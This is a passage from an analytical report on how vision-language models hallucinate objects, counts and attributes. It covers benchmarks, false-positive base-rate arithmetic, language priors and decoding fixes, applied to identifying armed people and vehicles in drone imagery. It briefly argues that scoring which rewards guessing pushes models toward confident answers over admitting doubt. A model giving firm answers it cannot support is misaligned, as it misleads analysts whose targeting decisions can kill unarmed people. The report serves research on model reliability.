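| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 21.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

The three GPT models barely differ, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, has the lowest rate on existence. But the scoring is rough. An answer counts as a hallucination if it resembles one of the wrong answers annotators listed in advance, or if a GPT model classifies it as matching one. On yes/no questions, either a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no" can count. Zhou and colleagues compared this measure with human judgments, and the recall and F1 they report imply that people agreed with only about 55% of the answers it flagged. The true rates may well be lower than those in the table, and small differences between models mean little.

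The team then used fuzzing, a method from software testing in which a program keeps altering the input to find cases that fail. The program added distracting backgrounds to the images, degraded them, or surrounded the question with irrelevant or misleading text. GPT-5.2's overall hallucination rate rose from about 28% to 34%. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered that there was no car in a picture, then reported one after the program changed the picture's style and the wording of the prompt. A score on clean images is probably optimistic for a battlefield, although smoke, glare and camouflage are not the same as these alterations.

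Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Blind-Spots-Bench*. In October 2025 they asked students for questions that were easy for people but leading chatbots got wrong. On the 43 questions with images, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 66.9% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 58.7%, a rapid improvement on their predecessors, Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.0%) and GPT-5 (37.8%). Counting remained difficult, with the best model scoring 57% on 21 counting questions.

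The scores are a poor guide to how often these models err in ordinary use, because the questions were found by searching for failures. The set is also small, and there is no human score for comparison. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the results may understate what the best systems can do. Other tests suggest that scores can also overstate ability. Models count less accurately when an image has been edited to break a familiar pattern, and they can answer some benchmark questions without the image.

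None of these benchmarks gives a false-positive rate for weapons. A commander would need one measured on images like those the system will process, and would have to combine it with an estimate of how common armed people are.

### From a false-positive rate to a number of false targets

A false-positive rate of 3% means that the system raises an alarm for 3% of the people who are not armed, not that 3% of its alarms are false. If almost everyone is unarmed, those false alarms can far outnumber the people who have weapons.

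Suppose a system examines 10,000 people, of whom 50 are armed. It correctly identifies 90% of the armed people and wrongly identifies 3% of the unarmed people as armed. These illustrative rates do not come from any tested model.

- It correctly flags 90% of the 50 armed people, which is 45.
- It wrongly flags 3% of the 9,950 unarmed people, which is about 299.
- It flags about 344 people in all, and 45 of them are armed. The precision is 45/344, or 13%.

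So about 87 of every 100 people the system marks as armed have no weapon. The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where s is the share of armed people the system finds, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate, meaning the share of people who are armed. Here s is 0.9, f is 0.03 and b is 0.005.

If the same system is tested on images half of which contain a weapon, b is 0.5 and precision is 97%. POPE has a similar balance, since half of its questions ask about an object that its labels mark as present. Both precision figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only the test result would expect 3 in every 100 alarms to be false, instead of 87.

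| Armed people among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 299 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 270 | 77% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 150 | 97% |

The 13% applies to searches over towns, roads and crowds, but not to every use. Military analysts choose where to point a drone rather than scanning 10,000 random people, and in a front-line trench most of the people may be soldiers with rifles. But the base rate can change quickly. When soldiers withdraw from a village and its residents return, the system's precision falls, even though its software and test scores stay the same.

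An alarm with a precision of 13% raises the chance that a flagged person is armed from 0.5% to 13%. That is a good reason to look more closely, but it is far below the "reasonable certainty" that positive identification requires.

To reach a precision of 90% among these 10,000 people, the system could wrongly flag only 5 of the 9,950 who are unarmed, a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. Existing tests are too small to confirm a rate that low. Each version of POPE includes about 1,500 questions about absent objects. A model that made no false reports on them could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 0.2%, the system would wrongly flag about 20 people alongside the 45 it correctly flagged, and its precision would be 69%.

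The calculation also assumes that the system judges each person once. A drone that follows someone for several minutes may submit many frames. If the software marks a person as armed after a positive answer on any frame, and errors on different frames are independent, a false-positive rate of 3% per frame becomes 46% over 20 frames. Requiring several frames to agree would lower the rate, but only to the extent that the errors are independent.

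### Whether a second check makes different mistakes

The obvious remedy is to have a second system check the roughly 344 flagged people. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first system's. For an unarmed person, this means that a false alarm from the first system does not make one from the second any more likely. The second system confirms 90% of the 45 armed people, or about 41, and wrongly confirms 3% of the 299 unarmed people, or about 9. Precision rises from 13% to about 82%, but the two systems together miss 9 or 10 of the 50 armed people, where the first alone missed 5.

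But if the second system repeats the first one's errors, it also labels the same 45 armed and 299 unarmed people as armed, and precision stays at 13%. This is more dangerous than having no second check, because each report now seems to have two sources.

Most real pairs of systems will fall in between, and a small overlap is enough to undo much of the benefit. If the second system still finds 90% of the armed people but repeats one in five of the first system's false alarms, precision is about 40%. If it repeats half of them, precision is about 21%. A tester can't work out the overlap from the two systems' separate error rates, and has to run both on the same unarmed people and count how often both are wrong.

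A large overlap in errors is likely when the same model does the second check. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviewed 116 works and concluded that agreement among repeated answers from one model is not independent evidence. When a model verifies its own draft, it draws on the same knowledge that produced the draft. Huang's review is mainly about text, but the reasoning carries over to images. If a tripod looks like a rifle from a certain angle, it will still look like one when the model processes the same frame again.

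Santelmo and colleagues found that such errors can persist over repeated attempts. They gave each model four attempts at every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 66.9% of its attempts at image questions. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have answered about 99% of the questions correctly at least once. It did so on only 76.7%, failing 10 of the 43 questions all four times. GPT-5.5 failed 11 of them all four times. The students had looked for questions that models found difficult, so the pattern may be weaker on ordinary images. Still, the difficulty came largely from the question and the image.

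A different company's model might make different mistakes, but it may have been trained on similar pictures, and it would still be given the same ambiguous frame. New evidence is more likely to make the errors independent. For the man on the road, that could be a photograph from the other side, or one taken a minute later, when the tripod is standing on its three legs.

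## How language priors override visual evidence

A VLM that reports a tripod as a rifle may have failed to make out the tripod in the image. Or it may have had good visual evidence of a tripod and still written "rifle" because the preceding words made "rifle" much more likely. Researchers call this second error language bias. Cropping or sharpening the image should help a model that couldn't make out the tripod, but it helps less when the preceding words very strongly favor "rifle".

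### The language prior in odds

Formally, the language prior is the probability that the model gives each possible next token without the image V, from only the question T and the words it has already written:

$$p(y_j \mid T, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Odds make it easier to compare two candidate words. If W stands for the question and the words so far, then

$$\frac{p(\text{rifle} \mid V, W)}{p(\text{tripod} \mid V, W)} = \frac{p(\text{rifle} \mid W)}{p(\text{tripod} \mid W)} \times E$$

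where E is the factor by which adding the image changes the odds. Suppose that the words "The man is carrying a" favour "rifle" over "tripod" by 20 to 1, and that the image favours "tripod" by 8 to 1, so E is 1/8. The odds with the image are 20 × 1/8 = 2.5 to 1 in favour of "rifle". If no other word is in contention, "rifle" has a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 71%.

The image evidence in this example is good enough to give "tripod" a probability of 89% if the language prior favoured neither word. But to overcome a prior of 20 to 1 for "rifle", the image would have to favour "tripod" by more than 20 to 1, and it does not. Software that always takes the most probable word will therefore write "rifle" every time.

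A sensible language prior improves a model's guesses about blurred pictures. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine an expectation with new evidence. A prior of 20 to 1 for "rifle" would be reasonable in a place where men carry rifles 20 times as often as tripods. But the model learned its prior from training data, and the prior doesn't change when the drone moves from a trench to a village. If men in the village carry tripods 20 times as often as rifles, the same image should lead to odds of 160 to 1 for "tripod".

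### What NoLan tested

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tried to find out whether the image encoder or the language model causes hallucinations. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder. CLIP's developers trained that encoder together with a text encoder so that a photograph and a matching caption get similar vectors. The team could therefore test the image encoder without LLaVA's language model.

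Ren and colleagues took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly in the random version of POPE, a yes/no test about objects in everyday photographs. For each question, they wrote a phrase such as "A photo of an elephant" and measured how similar its vector was to the image's vector. This method gave the right answer for 83% of the questions. They concluded that the image encoder detects the objects and that the language model is the main cause of the errors.

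The probe is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. The team counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a "no" about an object that was there. The precision and recall they report imply that about 82% of the wrong answers were such misses, so a probe that always answered "present" would have scored about 82% on this set. On the remaining questions, where LLaVA had answered "yes" about an absent object, the probe was right only about 15% of the time. This supports the idea that LLaVA misses objects its encoder has detected, but not that the encoder's output contains the correct answer when LLaVA reports an object that isn't there.

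Their other experiment used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the model's output probabilities with and without the image. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It averaged 1.20 when LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered wrongly, so the image changed the probabilities much less when the answer was wrong. In one example, a picture showed Snow White with six dwarfs, and the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 answered "seven" with or without the picture.

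This is consistent with a dominant language prior, but also with a failure in the encoder. If the encoder supplies little useful evidence, E is close to 1, and the probabilities with and without the image are again similar.

### NoLan's decoding rule

Ren and colleagues used the comparison to change how the model chooses words, a type of method known as contrastive decoding. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a score called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds. NoLan runs the model twice at each step, once with the image and once without, and combines the two sets of logits:

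$$\ell_{\text{NoLan}} = \ell_m + \alpha(\ell_m - \ell_u)$$

Here the logits with the image are ℓₘ, the logits from text alone are ℓᵤ, and α controls the strength of the correction. In the simple version, NoLan-Base, α is 1. For the man on the road, this gives

$$\frac{2.5^2}{20} = 20 \times \left(\frac{1}{8}\right)^2 = 0.31$$

or 3.2 to 1 in favour of "tripod". The rule corrects the error by counting the image evidence twice, leaving the prior in place.

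NoLan-Plus varies α at each step:

$$\alpha = 0.8 \times \left(\tanh\frac{1}{\gamma} + 1\right)$$

where γ is the average of the two KL divergences, one in each direction, between the outputs with and without the image. The value of α ranges from 0.8 to 1.6 and is highest when the two outputs are similar, which is when Ren and colleagues had found more errors. In the tripod example it is about 1.6, and the odds become about 11 to 1 for "tripod".

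The team tested three older models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP, on POPE questions from three image collections. NoLan-Plus improved accuracy for every model on every collection, by up to 8.4 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from less random word choice, because the comparison runs sampled words according to their probabilities, while NoLan's rule tends to concentrate probability on the most likely word.

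For false targets, the change in false positives matters more than accuracy. The following rates are for the MSCOCO photographs, and the false-positive rates follow from the precision and recall that Ren and colleagues report:

| Model and POPE version | False positives, ordinary | False positives, NoLan-Plus | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, NoLan-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 6.2% | 2.1% | 83.3% | 87.0% |
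| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 14.8% | 9.1% | 79.0% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | 0.5% | 6.4% | 83.7% | 88.6% |

Weakening the language prior of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, made it more accurate because it missed fewer objects, but it also reported absent objects about 12 times as often. This is probably because the model leans towards "no" when it has no image, so weakening that prior makes it answer "yes" more often. The rate at which it reported absent objects rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, which would mean about 640 false alarms instead of 50 among 9,950 unarmed people.

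*When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-VL-32B. On 70 questions about absent objects from POPEv2, a successor to POPE, NoLan turned 12 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected none. NoLan's rule can also amplify misleading visual evidence. If the tripod looks like a rifle from a certain angle, and the image favours "rifle" by 3 to 1 while the words favour "tripod" by 2 to 1, NoLan-Base raises the probability of "rifle" from 60% to 82%.

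### Between seeing the evidence and choosing the word

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (September 2026), Fang, Chen and colleagues tried to find where the error enters. They gave models photographs with captions missing one word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." From the words alone, a model might fill in "volleyball", but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball.

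The team divided the task into four stages: finding the relevant object or activity, linking it to the right people, rejecting the misleading alternative, and completing the caption. They tested the first three with yes/no questions. They don't claim that a model works through these stages in order. The table covers captions that the model completed wrongly from the text alone. It separates those where the model kept the wrong word after receiving the image from those where it corrected itself. The ranges are for four small open models.

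| Stage | Example question | Right answer | Correct when the model kept the wrong word | Correct when it changed to the right word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the evidence | Is soccer being played? | Yes | 64–93% | 78–99% |
| Linking it to the people | Are the women playing soccer? | Yes | 74–89% | 89–98% |
| Rejecting the alternative | Are the women playing volleyball? | No | 16–30% | 53–61% |

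Even when the models kept the wrong word, they usually answered correctly that there was soccer and that the women were playing it. They then also agreed that the women were playing volleyball. The average gap between the two groups of captions was about 10 points at each of the first two stages and 34 points at the third. A model with the same weakness could agree that the man on the road is carrying a tripod and then agree that he is carrying a rifle, and an analyst who asked only about the rifle would miss the contradiction.

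This result is hard to interpret because the right answer was "yes" throughout the first two stages and "no" throughout the third, so a model that tends to agree with any question would produce much of the same pattern. That tendency alone does not explain why the models did so much worse at the third stage on captions where they kept the wrong word, but mixing "yes" and "no" answers at every stage would have made the comparison clearer.

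Fang and colleagues also looked at captions for which a model had answered all the yes/no questions correctly. The model still completed some of these captions wrongly, and did so more often when its language prior was very strong. When the prior favored the model's text-only answer over the right one by at least 99 to 1, accuracy was between 90% and 96%, depending on the model. With weaker priors, it was between 93% and 98%. The largest drop, 7.8 points, reflects one error in 43 captions with weaker priors and ten in 99 with strong ones. A strong prior may therefore override evidence that the model has already reported correctly, but this accounts for few of the errors.

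To test the prior more directly, the team reworded captions without changing what they described. One reworded caption had a woman holding a mushroom "in front of" a girl instead of "up to" her. Such changes could weaken the prior and alter the final word while the answers to the yes/no questions stayed the same. The team selected the examples to show that this can happen, so they don't indicate how often it does. The new wording might also have affected the final word in some way other than by weakening the prior.

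Larger models seem less prone to the problem. Gemma 3 12B passed all three stages on 935 captions, while the smaller Gemma 3 4B passed them on 193. Fang and colleagues suggest that testing stronger models will require ambiguous or incomplete visual evidence, which is common in drone footage.

### Other causes

The encoder may produce almost identical vectors for a man with a tripod and a man with a rifle. The language model then cannot tell them apart and answers from its prior, so the result looks like language bias although the fault lies in the encoder. *SDCD* (2026) argues that encoders contribute to hallucination by relying on local texture when an object's overall structure is unclear. The dark metal tubes of a tripod beside a man's shoulder could match a rifle in texture, even though the tripod has a different overall shape. *Watch Closely* (2025) attributes hallucination to both parts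 of the model, each with its own type of error. The NoLan probe fits that view, since CLIP usually matched the absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 had reported.

**The model may use the image less as its answer grows.** In a language model, a mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. As the answer gets longer, the image tokens become a smaller share of those earlier tokens. Ren and colleagues used 60 questions to measure how much the image changed LLaVA-1.5's output at each position. The change, measured as KL divergence, was 1.36 for the first token, 0.53 for the second and 0.42 for the thirteenth, with some rises in between.

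This decline doesn't prove that the model stops using the image. The text-only run received the words already written, which carried information from the image. Once the answer contains "a man on a road", the model can predict "road" again without the picture. Many later tokens are also grammatical words that any model could predict. But relying on earlier words can also preserve an early mistake, such as a false "rifle".

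**Models may learn to link objects that often appear together in training data.** In one of the NoLan examples, LLaVA-1.5 added a suitcase and a truck when describing a picture of a taxi. LLaVA's false-positive rate also rose from 6.2% for random absent objects to 14.8% for absent objects that often appear with those in the photograph. Co-occurrence in the training data is one source of the language prior. It can also affect the vision encoder, because CLIP learned from photographs paired with captions. A model trained on many pictures of soldiers with rifles could learn to associate the two in its language model, its encoder, or both.

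**Training may reward a guess over an admission of doubt.** Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I can't tell". If a model correctly assigns "rifle" a 71% probability, it would average 0.71 points by answering and none by abstaining. If the test instead deducted three points for a wrong answer, the model would average 0.71 − 3 × 0.29 = −0.16 points by answering, and would do better to abstain. Many benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. Chen, Hu and Luo, for example, counted any output without a valid answer as wrong. If developers train models to do well under such rules, they encourage firm answers to doubtful questions.

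This incentive explains why the model writes "rifle" or "tripod" when it could express doubt, but not why it chooses "rifle" over "tripod". None of the experiments on language priors described here varied the training reward, so they provide no direct evidence for or against this explanation. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of one model, giving only one of them credit for abstaining, and comparing their false reports.

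### Experiments that separate the causes

To test whether a model's errors come from its expectations or from poor perception, researchers can show it an ordinary picture and a version altered to conflict with common sense. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such pairs, including hands with five fingers in one version and six in the other, and asks the same question about both. If a model answers correctly about the ordinary hand but wrongly about the altered one, poor perception of hands alone can't explain the error. The test also records how often the wrong answer is the one that fits the ordinary picture, which a model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick a third of the time.

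On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 94.7% on the ordinary pictures and 58.9% on the altered ones, and the ordinary answer accounted for 73% of its errors on the altered pictures. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.0% and 81.7%, and the ordinary answer accounted for 58% of its errors. Both models therefore tended to err towards what is normal, but accuracy fell by 35.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and only 7.3 for Gemini.

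These pairs don't show which part of the model the expectation comes from. An image encoder that had seen millions of five-fingered hands might produce nearly the same vectors for a hand with six. In July 2026, Chen, Hu and Luo, who had also worked on CDH-Bench, asked models the same questions without any image. In 70% of the cases where Qwen3-VL-32B chose a wrong option about an altered picture, it chose the one it had favoured without an image. The figure for LLaVA-1.6-34B was 77%.

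On yes/no questions the figures were 90% and 92%, but these are harder to interpret because the no-image answer can reflect a habit of saying "yes" or a reaction to the order of the claims. When the team swapped the order, Qwen's no-image answers consistently favoured the ordinary state in only 57% of cases, and LLaVA's in 47%. Chen, Hu and Luo therefore treat the no-image score as an estimate of the prior, not a direct measurement.

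Selective Prior Calibration is meant to recover the right answers by subtracting from each option's score part of the score the model gives that option without the picture. It changes an answer only when another option then scores clearly higher. On 230 altered pictures with multiple-choice questions, it corrected 21 of Qwen's 77 errors and introduced 3 new ones. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely changed. The gain disappeared when the no-image scores were shuffled among the options or taken from a different question.

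This is the clearest evidence here that a prior can override visual information the model has encoded. The method used only the model's own scores, so where it corrected an answer, some evidence for the right one must have reached the output and been outweighed. The other 56 of the 77 errors remain unexplained. The encoder may have lost the evidence, or the correction may have been too weak.

Chen, Hu and Luo also tried PAI, a method that increases attention to the image. It raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 0.4 points for Qwen and 1.3 points for LLaVA, while their own method raised it by 7.8 and 7.0 points. Too little attention to the image therefore seems a poor explanation for most of these errors, although another way of increasing attention might work better. In older tests on POPE, PAI had raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by about 3 points, but PAI also subtracts text-only scores,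 so that gain is hard to attribute to attention. Fang and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether more attention to the image reduces language bias.

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five open models about objects that were absent from a picture but often appear with the objects in it. They then added random noise to the image vectors until accuracy fell to chance, and restored one component of the network at a time to its state in the run without noise. If restoring a component shifted the answer, that component had carried relevant information.

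The team found one group of components that had more influence in correct answers and another that had more influence in hallucinations. Turning down the second group reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76%, whereas turning down randomly chosen components tended to increase them slightly. Overall accuracy fell by at most 2 points. But if a model's accuracy fell while it made fewer false reports, it must also have missed more objects that were present, so part of the reduction may have come from a greater tendency to answer "no".

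Liu and colleagues also found that, during hallucinations, components that normally support the right answer supported the false one. They infer that the visual evidence was present and that the language prior had changed what these components represent. The experiment can't establish this, because it restored each component to the state it had in a run that ended in the wrong answer. An encoder that had misread the picture from the start would produce the same reversal.

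The results for other types of error are better evidence for separating the causes. Without further tuning, the same adjustment reduced false claims about relations by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. It meaningfully reduced false claims about attributes in only two, by 17% and 23%. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong attributes may come more from imprecise visual features than from language priors. If so, a developer who suppressed the prior to stop a model from reporting tanks that aren't there would still need to test separately whether the model reports burnt-out tanks as operational.

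## Wrong counts and attributes in images that break a familiar pattern

A counterfactual image is a picture edited to break a familiar pattern, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leading models of early 2025 could count things in such images, and the models mostly gave the familiar number. Models from 2026 do better, but most still lose much of their accuracy when a picture is unusual.

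### The VLMBias test

The VLMBias test has 1,392 images on seven subjects. The team used image generators to give 91 animals an extra leg and to alter the logos on cars and shoes. They drew the rest with code: flags with one star or stripe too many or too few, chessboards with a piece missing or swapped, game boards with an extra or missing row or column, optical illusions, and grids with a pattern the team invented.

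Each image comes with three questions. For a puma with five legs, they are:

1. "How many legs does this animal have?"
2. "Count the legs of this animal."
3. "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"

The first two questions measure counting, and the third checks whether the model can reject the familiar description. For the counting questions, the team also calculated a bias rate, the share of all answers that match a familiar but wrong answer chosen in advance. If a model answers 100 questions about five-legged animals with "5" ten times, "4" seventy times and other numbers twenty times, its accuracy is 10% and its bias rate is 70%. A model that merely counted badly would probably also answer "6" fairly often.

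The five models tested were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on 66 unmodified images. On the counterfactual images, their counting accuracy averaged 17.05% and their bias rate 75.70%.

| Subject | Correct | Familiar but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
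| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The illusions raise the average accuracy, which is about 11% without them. They come with yes/no questions, and half of the illusions are unaltered, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score 50% on them.

The models could have scored 100% on the unmodified images without counting anything, because the familiar count is also the right one there. The score establishes only that they recognised a puma and recalled how many legs pumas have. On the third question, accuracy fell from 100% on original images to 25% on edited ones. A habit of answering "yes" would contribute to that fall, since "yes" was right for every original image and wrong for every edited one.

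Volunteers who saw a picture for two seconds counted the animal's legs correctly on 94% of the edited images, so the extra legs were visible.

### What the controls rule out

Some earlier tests put the familiar claim into the question, for example by asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat. Vo and colleagues avoided suggesting an answer in their counting questions by using neutral wording, such as "this animal", or "stylized curves" for the Nike logo. When they named the subject in the question for two of the models, average accuracy fell from 18.4% to 13.7%. Writing the name at the top of the image, such as "Adidas" above a shoe, lowered the five models' average from 17.05% to 12.6%. A brand name doesn't indicate how many stripes a particular shoe has, so the drop suggests that words can strengthen the language prior.

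Image size explains little of the failure. The team scaled every image to three sizes, with a longer side of 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels, and accuracy rose only from 15.4% at the smallest size to 18.3% at the largest. The size of the detail may still matter. The models scored 17.6% on shoe logos but 0.4% on car logos, which fill much less of the picture. A gun barrel in a drone image may be closer in relative size to a car logo than to a shoe logo.

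Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and cut the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%. The familiar surroundings had evidently encouraged the familiar answer. But the bias rate fell by about 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21, so roughly half of the familiar answers that disappeared were replaced by correct counts and half by different mistakes, because many of the biased models also counted poorly.

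Among models that write out their reasoning before answering, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues call this decline overthinking, but they did not control the length of the reasoning, so hard questions may have produced both the long reasoning and the errors. The model o3 used no reasoning on 36% of the questions, which probably explains some of its failures.

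The team trained a simple classifier to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals using the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier was right 95% of the time, while the full model was right about half the time and nearly always answered "4". The encoder's output may therefore have contained information about the extra leg. But the images of five-legged animals had gone through an additional round of editing, and the classifier could have learned to recognise traces of that editing.

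The five models also failed when they received the original and the edited animal side by side. They correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time when asked whether both had the same number of legs. An analyst who relied on such a model to compare yesterday's picture of a vehicle with today's could miss a change.

### When the expectation comes from the image itself

The patterned grids test for an expectation that a model cannot have learned in training. Each grid has between 6 and 12 cells on a side, and each cell contains circles or tally marks. The cells on the edge contain one, those in the next ring contain two, and the number keeps rising towards the centre. The team then altered one cell. In a 7 × 7 grid, for example, a cell in the third ring might have two circles where the rest of the ring has three, and the model has to count the circles in that cell.

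The models answered correctly 22.4% of the time and gave the number that fits the pattern 43.5% of the time. Since the pattern was new, Vo and colleagues conclude that the surrounding cells can bias an answer in the same way as prior knowledge. Some of these errors may have a simpler explanation, because a model that read the wrong cell in the same ring would also report three circles, even with no expectation from the pattern. Comparing these answers with answers about the same cell shown alone would help separate the two explanations.

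### Newer models

The figures above are out of date. Vo and colleagues later tested two models from the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30.7% while xAI's Grok 4 scored 17.7%. GPT-5's progress was very uneven, with 85% on chess pieces but only 5% on animals' legs.

The closest recent equivalent is *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which has 554 pairs of ordinary and edited images, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six. Sixteen models, most of them open, chose among four possible counts and averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 97.5% on the edited images. In 77% of their errors on edited images, the models chose the familiar count. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on edited ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B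 did better on the edited images, with 64.6%. These models ran with reasoning switched off, which may understate what they can do, although switching it on in four open models added only 3.8 points on average.

In *CounterCount*, models gave the familiar count 64% to 67% of the time when the team had removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, but 22% to 36% of the time when the team had added something. The models can detect an added part, but their prior can fill the gap left by a missing one. The result on missing parts is the paper's most useful for target identification.

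Unusual attributes cause similar errors. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) edited counts, object parts, logos, everyday objects and medical scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the edited ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The questions referred to what is usual, which made them harder than neutral ones. Cropping or enlarging the relevant area helped both models, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

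Training can improve counting on edited images. The 2025 tests included Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters whose developers had trained it to point at objects. It counted 74% of the altered animals correctly, against 2% for the five leading models. But narrow training may not carry over to other objects. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training two small models on drawings of animals with varying numbers of legs raised their scores on the VLMBias animals from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent. A developer who trained a model to detect missing guns would have to test separately whether it could detect missing wheels.

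An easier remedy is to put solved examples in the prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models 16 examples that mixed ordinary and edited images. The tasks covered counts, colours, shapes, directions and positions. Accuracy on edited images rose by 27 points for the largest Qwen3-VL model and 15 points for the 32-billion-parameter version, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed overall. But both models became 6 to 7 points less accurate at counting in ordinary images. The examples may have biased the models towards unusual answers as well as making them rely more on the image. An army that prompted a model with pictures of decoys and stripped vehicles could therefore get more wrong answers about normal vehicles.

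### What this could mean for military scenes

None of these tests used military images, so applying their results to targets is an inference. An armoured vehicle may have lost its gun, or an army ambulance may share a hull with an armed carrier. If models handle missing weapons as they do missing legs, they would often report the gun found on the familiar version, and the ambulance would appear to be a fighting vehicle. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back is the opposite case, because the weapon is an addition, and the models in *CounterCount* were better at noticing additions.

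Suppose six men in a line carry rifles and a seventh, who may be a medic or a captured civilian, carries nothing. This case most resembles the patterned grids, because the other six men set the pattern. If the model has learned that men in such groups usually carry weapons, that prior knowledge could also lead it to report that the seventh man is armed. A report of "seven armed men" would then have the right count but one false attribute, which could get the seventh man killed.

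An inflatable decoy of a missile launcher might have a visible seam or wheels that don't touch the ground. The effect of removing the background suggests that parking the decoy among real trucks, where a launcher normally stands, would make a model more likely to call it a launcher despite those details. An analyst could crop the picture to show only the decoy, but cropping can also remove useful evidence, such as the absence of tyre tracks behind it.

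A model's overall accuracy depends on how often it sees unusual images. If they are rare, a test made of exceptions such as five-legged dogs may reveal little about ordinary use, because a model that answers "four" will almost always be right. With the average accuracies from *CounterCount*, a model would be right 91.2% of the time overall if 1% of images were unusual, which is almost the same as on ordinary images alone. If 30% were unusual, it would be right 79% of the time.

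War makes exceptions to familiar patterns common. Shells remove turrets and wheels, crews weld improvised cages onto tanks, and armies build decoys because observers trust familiar shapes. An enemy who learned which details a model overlooks could also produce more of these unusual scenes. Average accuracy across all images gives no extra weight to the cases where an error would do the most harm, such as a disarmed vehicle or an unarmed man.

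The reply establishes that unusual scenes matter in war, but not that models would handle them as badly as they handle pictures of five-legged dogs. News photographs contain many burnt-out tanks, so a wreck may itself be a familiar pattern. The results of Alzahrani and colleagues are consistent with this, since models were right about 82% of the edited buildings but only 20% of the edited insects and other crawling creatures. Real cottages vary in their number of chimneys, while healthy beetles always have six legs. A tank's main gun may be a fixed feature like the beetle's legs, and its fuel drums and aerials may vary more, like the chimneys. Researchers could check by testing models on photographs of the same vehicles with and without their guns, which would also avoid the unnatural look of edited pictures.

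## Questions that assume a target, and answers given without an image

A language prior depends on the question as well as on training, so an analyst can strengthen it by accident. "What is the man holding?" assumes that he is holding something, but it allows any object as an answer. "Is he holding a weapon?" mentions weapons, but "no" is a complete answer. "What weapon is he holding?" assumes that he has a weapon, so "a rifle" or "a pistol" fits the question but "a tripod" does not. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and when it is false, a model can answer correctly only by rejecting it.

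In the earlier invented example, the words favoured "rifle" over "tripod" by 20 to 1 and the image favoured "tripod" by 8 to 1, which left odds of 2.5 to 1 for "rifle". If asking "What weapon is he holding?" raised the 20 to 1 to 200 to 1, the same image would leave odds of 25 to 1 for "rifle".

Training may give a model little practice in rejecting a question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues note in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) that people usually ask about a picture because something is visible in it.

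### Absent objects that the question presupposes

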